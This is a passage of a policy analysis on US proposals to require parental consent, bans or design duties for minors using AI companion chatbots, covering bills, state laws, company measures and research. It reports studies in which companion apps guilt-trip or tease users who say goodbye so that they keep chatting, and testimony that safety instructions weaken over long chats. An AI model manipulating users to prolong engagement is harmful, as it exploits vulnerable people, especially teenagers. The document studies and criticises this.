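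The proposal has its own drawbacks. Parents would receive alerts about words such as "depression" and "sex", which could expose questions that a teenager wanted to ask in private. The proposal also exempts developers with fewer than a set number of monthly users, which spares them expense but could leave the least supervised apps outside the rule.

The CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would require notice to parents and verifiable parental consent before a minor could create a chatbot account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously in August 2026. In the committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention says that parents, "not government or private companies", have the fundamental responsibility for directing a child's upbringing. The Bull Moose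 Project, a conservative advocacy group, praised the bill for prioritising safety without banning the technology. The HSA Coalition also supported it, but conceded that the safeguard "still rests on the vigilance of parents and family".

If good studies found that companions rarely harm teenagers, Potenza's argument would be much weaker, but the Southern Baptists' argument would not, because it starts from parental authority. However, their view leaves a child with little protection when a parent says yes to an unsafe product, unless the law also sets limits that parents cannot waive.

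## The case against one rule for all minors

Ellen Wartella objected to the age limit in the majority's rule, and Desmond Patton objected to the rule itself. Two technology policy organisations outside the Council have opposed similar rules in Congress, partly for other reasons.

### Wartella's objection to the age

Wartella is an emerita professor of communication who helped lead a national study of television violence in the 1990s, according to Children and Screens' *National Scientific Advisory Board*. She explained her vote by saying that most young people are "quite independent" by 18 and that rules for other media have typically used 12 or 13.

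Her point about independence is presumably that it grows in the years before 18, since the majority's rule would end at that age anyway. A 17-year-old may drive to a job, manage her own wages and look after a younger brother in the evenings, and it would be odd if she needed her mother's signature to talk to an AI companion. That argument is persuasive at 17 but much less so at 13. Wartella's lower limit would let a 13-year-old decide alone, so it would still treat 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same.

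In the US, the age of 13 comes mainly from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), notes that COPPA already applies to AI services. A companion can hardly work without collecting personal information, so US law already requires something close to the rule Wartella would accept, and her limit would change little for ten-year-olds and nothing for teenagers.

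The majority can reply that Congress chose 13 to protect children's data, so that choice is weak evidence of when a young person can handle software that acts as a friend. Some governments are also moving away from 13. In June 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed a British policy restricting social media for under-16s and said it was backing California legislation to delay accounts until 16. EU lawmakers are examining a Kids Act that followed the Parliament's resolution in favour of 16, according to the Lisbon Council's *Social Media Ban for Kids*. These examples weaken Wartella's appeal to 13, but they don't support 18.

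Wartella agrees with the seven-member majority about younger children, and Patton gave no view on a rule for them alone. So the 7–2 split is mostly a disagreement about teenagers.

### Patton's objection to a blanket rule

Patton, who studies how social media affects young people's well-being, wrote in the Children and Screens statement that a blanket rule "can replace the conversations parents should be having" about AI, trust, privacy and attachment. A parent who has approved an app may feel that they have dealt with the matter, much as people tick a box for terms they haven't read. Lauren Hale and Colleen Kraft instead expected a request for permission to start a conversation. Both effects could occur in different families.

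The majority's best reply is that many parents aren't having the conversation Patton fears losing, because they don't know their children use AI chatbots. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told senators on behalf of Common Sense Media that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew.

Patton also wrote that "cutting access often drives secrecy, not safety". A consent rule cuts access only when a parent refuses, or when a teenager expects a refusal and never asks. A girl in that position might give a false birth date or borrow an older cousin's account. If an AI character later encouraged her to hurt herself, she would have to admit the lie before she could ask her parents for help.

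Torney's figure suggests that parents are already unaware of a lot of use, which supports the majority's case. But a boy who has never mentioned an app can bring it up tomorrow without getting into trouble, whereas a boy who lied to get it may be too afraid to.

Patton's remaining objection concerns marginalised young people, who may need "a private first step" before they talk to anyone about a delicate topic such as coming out. In *Annenberg Answers*, a 2026 interview from the Annenberg School for Communication, he described chatbots as a place where young people can find words for something hard to say aloud. Suppose a 15-year-old thinks he is gay and doesn't know how his parents would react. Under a consent rule, he would first need their permission to use a companion, and they might well ask why he wanted it. Kraft counted that question as a benefit of the rule, but this boy isn't ready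 to answer it.

No member of the majority discussed such a case. They could answer that permission to use an app doesn't include permission to read the chats, so the boy could say he wanted to make up stories and keep the rest to himself. Dangerous advice could also do the most harm to frightened teenagers. Patton accepts part of this. In the same interview, he said that AI should not replace a clinician, a trusted adult or a crisis service, and he urged parents to be especially attentive when young people use chatbots for concerns such as self-harm or abuse.

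The boy could also ask ChatGPT the same questions without a parent's consent, since the Council's definition probably excludes it. The rule would therefore harm him less than Patton feared. If a legislature extended the rule to ChatGPT, Patton's objection would be much stronger.

Young people with disabilities might also be worse off under a consent rule. Patton told the interviewer that chatbots may help them rehearse social situations, name emotions or break a complex task into steps, though he said the evidence is still developing. The rule would probably block these uses less often, because a parent who knows about a child's disability has a reason to consent.

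Patton's profile, Children and Screens' *Desmond Upton Patton*, discloses advisory board roles at TikTok, Spotify and the police equipment maker Axon, as well as work advising AI start-ups. These ties don't do much to explain his vote. Companies might prefer to avoid a consent rule, but they would have little reason to welcome the strong default safeguards he wants instead.

### How an opt-in would differ from consent

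Patton didn't specify who would opt in under his "opt-in model after a parent-child conversation", so it's unclear how much the model differs from the majority's position.

If the parent opts the child in, the arrangement is parental consent with a conversation added. A parent can still block the account, which gives a teenager the same reason to go behind her parents' backs as under the majority's rule. If the young person opts in, the parent has a say but no veto, so a 16-year-old whose father objected could still open the account, with sexual role-play blocked and any other required safeguards switched on. Patton probably meant something closer to the second arrangement, since he worried about adults cutting off access.

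| Arrangement | Who decides for a 15-year-old | If the parent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consent until 18 (the majority) | The parent | The account stays locked |
| Consent until 12 or 13 (Wartella) | The teenager | The account opens, and the parent can only set rules at home |
| Opt-in by the parent (possible reading of Patton) | The parent, after a conversation | The account stays locked |
| Opt-in by the young person (likelier reading of Patton) | The teenager, after a conversation | The account opens with default safeguards |

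The opt-in works badly in Patton's own example of a boy coming out, because he would have to talk to a parent before taking the private first step. The decision would be his, but his parents would know about the companion and could ask why he wanted it.

The conversation would also be hard to enforce, because a company can't tell whether a mother and her son have talked. It could ask the son to tick a box, but he could do that without talking to her. If it asked the mother to confirm instead, she could block the account by not replying, which would give her the veto again.

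Patton may have meant the conversation as advice to families, not as a legal procedure. If so, a law could still require the default safeguards, which would protect a child even if no one at home had discussed the app. The majority has no obvious reason to oppose these safeguards. It could argue for adding a parent's veto, which matters most when a parent knows something the default settings don't account for, such as a child's recent depression.

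### Choice, privacy and access to information

EFF, a digital-rights non-profit, was objecting to the CHATBOT Act, which goes further than the Council did. According to Mullin, a company seeking consent for a teenager would have to offer the parent a "family account" with a full record of the teenager's conversations, tools for analysing them, and alerts if the teenager tried to get round the controls. Parents of teenagers could decline the account, but for children under 13 it would be the only way to use a chatbot.

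Mullin argues that families differ on how much independence to give a teenager, and that Congress would impose one model on all of them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) presents the same bill as a way to empower parents to limit harmful features and guide how chatbots interact with their children. A plain consent rule is easier to defend on this point than the bill because it doesn't prescribe a style of parenting. A mother who trusts her son can approve every app he asks for, but she would still have to prove that she is his mother, which she might resent when he is 17.

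The history of COPPA suggests another risk to family choice. Mullin writes that many companies found the law hard to comply with and barred children under 13 instead. Companion companies might respond to a consent rule by barring teenagers, even those whose parents would consent. Some companies would probably keep serving teenagers, who are a large part of their market. Members of the majority who think companions are unsafe might not mind if the others stopped.

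Mullin's main privacy concern is the stored conversations. Hackers, identity thieves and people suing the family could want a complete record of what a teenager said in confidence. The majority can fairly answer that it asked for parental permission, not surveillance. Companion apps already save parts of conversations to give the character a memory, so some of this danger exists without any new law.

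Mullin's concern about age checks is harder for the majority to answer, because it applies to any consent rule that companies take seriously. He expects companies to check identity documents, which reveal more than necessary, or to estimate users' ages, which leads to mistakes. *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, adds that adults would lose their anonymity if they had to prove their age. The majority has to argue that protecting minors justifies that loss.

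Mullin compares AI assistants to other sources of information. A 17-year-old can borrow a library book, search Google or read a newspaper online without a parent's permission, so he thinks the government shouldn't require permission for her to ask an AI assistant the same question. This is convincing if she asks about the causes of the First World War. It is less convincing for a companion, which, unlike a library book, can tell her it missed her or send her a notification after a day's silence. The comparison is therefore a strong objection to a law covering every chatbot, but a weaker one to a rule for companions only. The two uses can still overlap, because a teenager may ask a companion about contraception while it is playing the role of her boyfriend.

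EFF would prefer regulators to use existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can already act against deceptive AI products and breaches of COPPA, and it is investigating how AI companies test their products and protect minors. Families who want monitoring could choose a service that offers it. But these laws were already in force during the period in which Kelly Brownell says companies did not protect young people. Laws against deception also do little about a companion that works as advertised.

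### A child flag and optional controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, set out a more detailed alternative in August 2026. While EFF reports that individual donors supplied about 60% of its revenue in one year, ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among those who gave more than $10,000 in a year. Several of these companies offer chatbots, and ITIF's plan would spare them mandatory age checks, limits on flattery and a ban on targeted advertising. This is a reason to check ITIF's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

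ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) mainly proposes a "child flag". A parent setting up a phone could mark its user as a child. The operating system would signal this to apps and websites, and those with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content for the child. The parent would do this once per device, and chatbot companies wouldn't need to collect more personal information.

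The flag does nothing if parents never set it, or if a child uses an old phone the parents have forgotten about. It also blocks only what someone has classified as age-restricted, so it could fail because of a lenient rating like the one that let J.F. download Character.AI.

ITIF also wants platforms to offer optional parental controls that could set time limits, filter content, restrict flattering language or turn off rewards. It cites as harmful a companion that becomes "sad" or distant when a user fails to log in every day. ITIF would rather let parents limit such features than prohibit them, because what harms one child may be valuable to another. That argument is reasonable for time limits, but it is hard to think of a child who would benefit from a companion that reacts this way to a missed day.

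The majority could add that optional controls mostly protect children whose parents are already attentive, while a locked account requires every parent to make at least one decision. ITIF concedes that children can get around time limits by opening extra accounts or using a parent's.

ITIF's defence of flattery is weaker. It argues against banning flattery by citing a study in *Science* that found users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. But that finding also supports Paul Weigle's view that young people need help to judge the risks.

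Some of ITIF's proposals would protect children whatever their parents do. ITIF supports rules like California's, which require companion companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and report each year how often they did so. It also wants companions in roles like a teacher's or therapist's to have similar duties to report abuse. Members on both sides of the Council's vote could support these measures.

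Like Patton, ITIF worries about young people who want to discuss LGBTQ+ identities or their health in private. It opposes laws that would make companies collect logs of these conversations, partly because some parents don't have their child's best interests in mind. The majority's rule wouldn't give these parents the logs, but it would let them refuse to allow their child to use an AI companion.

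ITIF does not object to parental approval itself, and praises Meta for voluntarily barring teenagers from AI characters unless a parent approves, which is close to the rule the majority wants. It objects to making such restrictions law, partly because services would then have to check every user's age, including adults'. But Meta also has to know which users are teenagers before it can ask their parents.

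## The case that parental permission is too little

Requiring parental consent lets parents decide whether their child may use an AI companion, but it doesn't change the companion itself. Some critics of consent conclude that minors should not use companions at all. Others would let minors use them but make companies remove the dangerous features, whatever parents decide. Kelly Brownell voted for consent, but his warning against inaction by companies and government has a lot in common with this second view.

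### Common Sense Media's call to keep minors out

*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) set out Common Sense Media's position for a Senate subcommittee. Torney wanted companies to check ages and limit under-18s' access to dedicated companion apps such as Character.AI, to companion features in other products, and to emotional support from general-purpose chatbots. The organisation had also started a petition calling on Meta to disable its companions for everyone under 18, which would be a ban rather than a limit.

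Torney's argument rests mainly on how companions work. He thinks their praise, claimed feelings and follow-up questions are especially effective on teenagers. A girl who spends her evenings with a companion gets less practice at coping when a human friend disagrees, gets bored or goes home.

He also told senators that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, because the growing chat history pushes the company's safety instructions out of the model's working memory. If so, a mother who tries an app for ten minutes won't see how much less reliable its safeguards become after her daughter has chatted for several hours. Companies could probably fix this by repeating the instructions before every reply, so the problem supports a ban only until they do.

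Torney said that crisis features often work only when users state their intentions outright, a criticism he based on his organisation's own product tests. A boy who writes that nothing matters any more, rather than that he wants to die, may not get a helpline number.

Torney compared companions with toys and medicines, which companies can't sell for children without safety tests. This challenges the Council's majority more than Dimitri Christakis's field trip comparison does, because a parent's signature doesn't entitle a company to sell an untested medicine to a 14-year-old. But drug companies know what kind of trial they have to run, while companions have no agreed safety test, so a ban that lasts until they are safe could last indefinitely. Torney asked for mandatory safety testing and said that no teenager should use chatbots for mental health support "until models dramatically improve".

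He disagrees with the majority mostly about whether a parent could have a good reason to approve one of today's companions. A consent rule makes sense only if some parents could have one.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and it would turn the call for a ban into federal law. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote it the following spring. In the amended text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site, a chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of two conditions:

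- It persistently suggests affection or attachment towards the user, or engages in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures.
- It keeps up an identity or persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The bill defines a companion by how a chatbot behaves, whereas the Council defines it by what the makers designed it to do. Under the bill, a general-purpose chatbot could become a companion if it responded tenderly to a girl who told it about her parents' divorce. Its maker could respond by checking the girl's age, or by making the chatbot less warm until users proved they were adults. Since children do much of their confiding on general-purpose chatbots, making them less warm might affect more children than the ban itself.

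Under the bill, anyone who uses a companion would need an account. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after its enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing account, including those of adults, until the user passed an age check. Companies could accept a government identity document, age information already based on such a document from a bank, app store or phone account, or another commercially reasonable method, but not a typed birth date alone. If the check showed that the user was a minor, the company would have to refuse access, even if the minor's parents approved.

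A company that broke these rules would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, compared with $100,000 in the original bill. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation. The bill also creates two criminal offences, each with a fine of up to $250,000. One applies to anyone who makes a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers chatbots that push minors towards suicide, self-injury or violence. Both offences apply to every chatbot the bill covers, companion or not, so the bill imposes duties on companies as well as a ban.

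The committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026, by a vote that Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported as 22–0. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. Civil liberties groups had criticised the bill's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

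The GUARD Act has not become law. Its last action was on 11 May, when it went on the Senate's calendar to await a vote, according to *GUARD Act*, a page by the independent tracker Congress Docket. In mid-November, senators hoped to pass child-safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill. But the measure they had attached concerned lawsuits by victims of online sexual exploitation, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The GUARD Act will lapse if both chambers haven't passed it by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

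The House has passed a milder measure, the KIDS Act. For chatbots, it would require crisis resources for minors, a reminder to take a break after three hours and a statement that the user is talking to software. Several senators have called the House's package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### What a ban would take away

In June 2026, ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* objected to the ban because parents would have no way to consent or to register an account for their child. It added that a ban ignores the differences between 13- and 16-year-olds, and among 16-year-olds.

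Suppose an autistic 16-year-old uses a companion to rehearse conversations, and his parents and therapist all think it helps. Under the GUARD Act, none of them could approve it. Common Sense Media would have to argue that such cases are too rare, or the benefit too uncertain, to justify letting every other family consent too. That may be true, but it would need evidence.

ITIF also warns that the ban could cover AI tutors and coaches. The risk is real but smaller than ITIF suggests. A program that only explains fractions doesn't simulate a relationship, so the bill wouldn't cover it. It might well cover a cartoon owl that teaches maths, remembers a child's bad day and says it missed her. The bill exempts software that can't respond outside a narrow purpose, but a tutor built on a large language model can usually talk about almost anything. The owl's makers could keep it on the market by removing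 the affection, which it doesn't need to teach maths.

ITIF's third example of a helpful use, therapy, is its weakest, because Torney thinks chatbots are unfit for it. The bill would also forbid any chatbot from presenting itself as a licensed therapist to users of any age.

ITIF expects courts to find that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech and whether users have a right to receive it. JCOTS, Virginia's technology commission, thinks it is too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state chatbot laws on these grounds.

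Age checks would burden adults too. EFF points out that the amended bill allows more methods than the first version but still ties them to a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans have no current government ID or major bank account. A consent rule would be even harder to run than a ban, because a company would have to establish that a second person is the user's parent, in addition to checking whether the user is an adult.

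### What design duties require

A design duty legally requires a company to build or leave out certain features, whatever parents decide. Tobey and colleagues compared the twelve state laws on companion chatbots and found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content, rewards for longer use and emotional manipulation, as well as tools that let parents manage privacy and screen time.

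Rewards are the easiest of these to regulate. A company chooses whether to give a child points for talking to a companion every day, and an inspector can open the app and check for them. Sexual content is harder to regulate because the model writes a new reply each time. A company can train the model to refuse and run a second program that checks every reply before the user sees it, but neither method catches everything. This is presumably why most of the laws require reasonable measures instead of perfect results.

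Emotional manipulation is even harder to define. Tobey and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that discourages a user from seeking help from adults, which nearly everyone would call manipulative. But a character that says "I enjoyed talking to you" when a boy logs off might be polite or might be giving him a reason to come back.

Under a crisis protocol, the software has to recognise when a user writes about suicide and refer them to a crisis service. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to plan for users who show severe or repeated signs of crisis. In Oregon, the company must use clinical best practice to decide what happens when a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving the helpline number. Most of the twelve laws require nothing beyond the referral, which does little for a teenager who ignores it.

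The main advantage of these company duties over parental consent is that they protect children whose parents are careless, busy or too trusting. They also apply for as long as a child uses the app, while a parent might give permission only once. But the rules are the same for every family, and a company can follow them all and still sell a companion that a particular child would be better off without.

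### How the state laws differ

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots less than a year apart. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compares the first, SB 243, with its successor, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026.

| Law | In force | Main duties towards minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | For known minors: disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content |
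| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor; assess risks before release; undergo independent audits; set protective defaults; offer parental controls |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Do not offer minors a companion if it is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions |
| New York (October 2026) | January 2027 | Do not expose minors to about a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature |

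SB 243's duties towards minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so companies have little reason to find out. Adam's Law removes the advantage of not knowing by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a minor. Apps will mostly get the age from the phone's operating system, which collects it at set-up. When a user opens a chatbot in a web browser, the company will need another method, and the state's proposed rules reject a self-declared age.

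Both California laws cover any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if its makers sell it for another purpose. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the laws to reach some general-purpose chatbots. If so, the laws would fit how children actually use AI better than the Council's definition does.

Adam's Law also requires protective defaults, including turning off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Without memory, a companion can't ask on Tuesday how Monday's maths test went, which makes it much less like a friend. That is probably the intention. If the company judges that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked or offer the child a direct link to a crisis line. Giving the company this choice protects a teenager who is afraid of her parents, but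 it also means other parents may never hear about the danger.

A company can avoid most of these duties by identifying minors and keeping them out. It then only has to check ages and publish how it does so. For a small company, that may be cheaper than risk assessments and audits, so a law that regulates companions for minors could remove many of those companions from the market.

Connecticut's law could have a similar effect. Most states require companies to take reasonable measures against bad replies. Connecticut forbids them to offer minors a companion at all if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the product "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Its list of interactions is longer than those in the other states' laws. JCOTS explains that even a model's developers can't predict exactly how it will answer. A strict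 court might therefore conclude that nearly any companion is capable of something on the list, which would make the law close to a ban. But good test results might persuade a more lenient court that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), New York's law forbids a companion from suggesting to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery, involve sexually explicit material, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The attorney general can sue, and a court could shut the chatbot down.

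When the legislature passed the bill in June, Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) described it as a ban on companions for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. ABC News describes a ban on certain features, which fits the signed law better. The effect may be similar, because a child may not find software much of a companion if it is barred from flattering them or claiming feelings, opinions or a relationship. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, which wants minors kept away from companions, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, so his organisation seems pleased with this alternative.

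The wording may cause trouble. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. If a tutor tells a boy his essay is excellent, it may be hard to tell whether the praise is flattery or accurate.

Weak enforcement and exemptions could undermine any of these laws. JCOTS notes that attorneys general often lack staff and money, and that no technical agency exists to settle what phrases like "reasonable efforts" mean. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators made changes the industry had requested, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still trying to exempt some of their key products from state rules.

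### Virginia's proposal for strict defaults

Virginia has not yet passed a chatbot law. JCOTS studied two failed bills for the legislature and recommended in August 2026 that lawmakers try again, with strict default rules that families could relax.

Some of its proposed defaults would apply to everyone. A chatbot would limit its flattery and would not imitate a person or engage in romantic or sexual conversation. Users who wanted the more intimate features would have to create an account and turn them on. Minors' accounts would have tighter settings, with no intimate features, no training on the child's chats and no memory between conversations. A parent could link an account to the child's and loosen the settings to suit the child's stage of development.

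JCOTS bases its case for acting now on the history of social media. It concludes that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, that research alone came too slowly to guide policy, and that a lack of public data delayed action. Marc Potenza could accept most of this reasoning, since it also justifies protection before the science is complete. But unlike the Council's statement, the commission's approach would require companies to report risks and incidents, and JCOTS would review the reports after a year.

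Unlike ITIF's optional parental controls, the Virginia defaults would also protect a child whose parents never open the settings. In effect, the proposal requires parental consent only for the memory and romance features, instead of for whole apps. A 15-year-old could ask a chatbot about coming out without anyone's permission, which meets much of Desmond Patton's concern about privacy.

JCOTS doesn't recommend a way to check ages, so a 14-year-old could claim to be 30 and switch on everything. The proposed parental controls also seem to let parents loosen any default. If so, a father could unlock romantic role-play for his 12-year-old, and a legislature would need to decide whether some settings should stay locked until 18.

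### What companies have done without a law

Three large companies restricted minors' use before most of these laws existed, though they were under pressure from lawsuits and, from September 2025, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

Character.AI made the biggest change, ending open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 and offering them other ways to use its characters, such as guided stories.

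OpenAI introduced linked accounts for parents and teenagers in September 2025. A linked parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. The parent can't normally read the conversations but may receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later end it, though OpenAI then notifies the parent. In January 2026 the company began using age prediction, which applies extra safeguards if an account's activity suggests the user is under 18. An adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age.

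Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. It suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether in January 2026 while it worked on a new version. By August, ITIF was praising the company for requiring a parent's approval.

Outsiders know little about how well any of this works. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots. A fair assessment would require knowing how many minors pass as adults, how many parents link their accounts and how often an alert arrives in time, and the companies have that information. Their assurances have not always been reliable. Torney testified in September 2025 that Meta had repeatedly claimed to have fixed problems that his testers could still reproduce.

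Judging by its design, Character.AI's restriction should work well for any account that the company correctly identifies as a minor's, because it blocks the chats altogether. OpenAI's linked accounts help only families that set them up. Age prediction doesn't depend on parents, but it will miss some teenagers and irritate some adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. A lawsuit isn't proof, but it suggests that those states don't consider the company's own measures sufficient.

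Voluntary measures also last only as long as the company wants them. Character.AI could reopen its chats to teenagers next year if it were losing users to a competitor, unless a law prevented it.

### How far each approach leaves room for consent

If Congress passed the GUARD Act, the Council's recommendation would apply in almost no cases. The Act would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well as it does, but a state law that let a 15-year-old use an AI companion with her mother's consent would be weaker than the Act's complete ban, so companies would still have to refuse her.

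A narrower ban could work alongside consent. Lawmakers could exclude younger children and require permission for teenagers, or allow only products that had passed a safety test and let parents decide whether their children may use them. They could also prohibit particular kinds of conversation. A bill that Senators Kim and Husted introduced in July 2026 takes roughly this approach. It would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators Curtis and Schiff, also combines duties on companies with a larger role for parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

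Design duties fit with consent more easily and could improve it. Adam's Law makes companies publish a child safety policy that explains how they prevent harm. A mother could read that policy before approving an app, which would give her information closer to what a field-trip form provides. If the policy was false, the state could act against the company, and she would not have to discover the problem herself.

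Lawmakers who combined the two would have to choose which protections a parent may waive. It seems reasonable to fix the rules on sexual content and self-harm for every minor, since few parents would have a good reason to relax them, and to let families decide on memory and time limits. A father could then turn on memory for a 16-year-old who is practising Spanish, but he could not turn on sexual role-play for her or her 12-year-old brother.

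## What is known of harm and benefit to minors

Lawmakers deciding which protections a parent may waive need to know how much harm each one prevents, and research only partly answers this. By late 2026, no one appears to have published a trial that assigned under-18s to use an AI companion, or a study that followed young companion users over time. In June 2026, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser acknowledged in *Beyond the headlines* that there are no robust, long-term data on how digital technologies affect children.

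Researchers have instead read teenagers' posts about companions, tested products by posing as teenagers in trouble, surveyed young people at a single point in time, and run experiments, mostly on adults. Their results are more relevant to some of the risks listed by Paul Weigle and other members of the Council's majority than to others.

### Dependence

The most detailed evidence on dependence in minors comes from Reddit. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts from 291 accounts on a forum about Character.AI. They searched more than two years of posts for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", used a language model to pick out posts by users aged 13–17, and removed irrelevant ones by hand.

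The researchers then looked for six signs psychologists use to identify a behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, and conflicts with the rest of their life, and the person feels bad without it and relapses after quitting. In 60 posts (19%), teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't cut down. In 43 (14%) they described a strong attachment to a character, in 40 (13%) they put the app ahead of everything else, and in 15 (5%) they had quit and gone back. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week.

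These percentages don't measure how common dependence is, because the researchers searched for posts about it. Minors who use companions without trouble have little reason to post on a forum about addiction. Nobody confirmed the posters' ages or hours of use either. But the posts are good evidence that some minors struggle to stop and are unhappy about it.

It is less clear whether companions start the trouble. In 39 posts, teenagers said they used the app to cope with stress or distress, and in 24 they had turned to it out of loneliness. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider research, describes one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The study was about AI in general, so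 companions could differ. If they don't, a teenager's dependence on a companion may be a sign that something else is wrong, which parents would need to deal with even if they refused the app.

An experiment also suggests that unhappy children find a warm chatbot more appealing. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 children aged 11–15 two short conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings. On a five-point scale, the children rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.6 on average and to the plainer one at 2.8. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. Because the children only read the conversations,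 the experiment can't show whether they would become dependent on a chatbot.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

Some companions try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps with 200 conversations each. In each conversation, they had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

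| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the character implied that it would suffer alone or hinted at a secret it had yet to share. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced none of these replies, which suggests that companies can avoid them.

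The 37.4% figure comes from goodbyes that the researchers scripted, although the paper's abstract calls them real. Some of the apps also offer fictional characters, and one written as a possessive vampire may object to the user leaving because the role calls for it. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. Farewells appeared in only 12–23% of conversations in three datasets, from Flourish, from an older chatbot called Cleverbot, and from an earlier experiment on loneliness. People who exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so the tactic probably reaches heavy users most often.

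De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults, with an average age of 42, chat to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who were told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user had repeated that they wanted to go.

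An extra minute and a half isn't dependence. It might matter more to a 13-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months, but De Freitas and colleagues experimented only on adults who were new to the chatbot. Their audit is still useful to lawmakers because it identifies a specific feature that parents signing a consent form would have no way of knowing about, and that companies could remove for everyone.

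### Lost company

Most teenagers still spend more time with their friends than with AI companions. In Children and Screens' December 2025 webinar *AI Companions and Kids*, Michael Robb of Common Sense Media said that 6% of the teenagers his organisation surveyed spent more time with AI companions than with people, and 13% spent about the same time with each. He also said that a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

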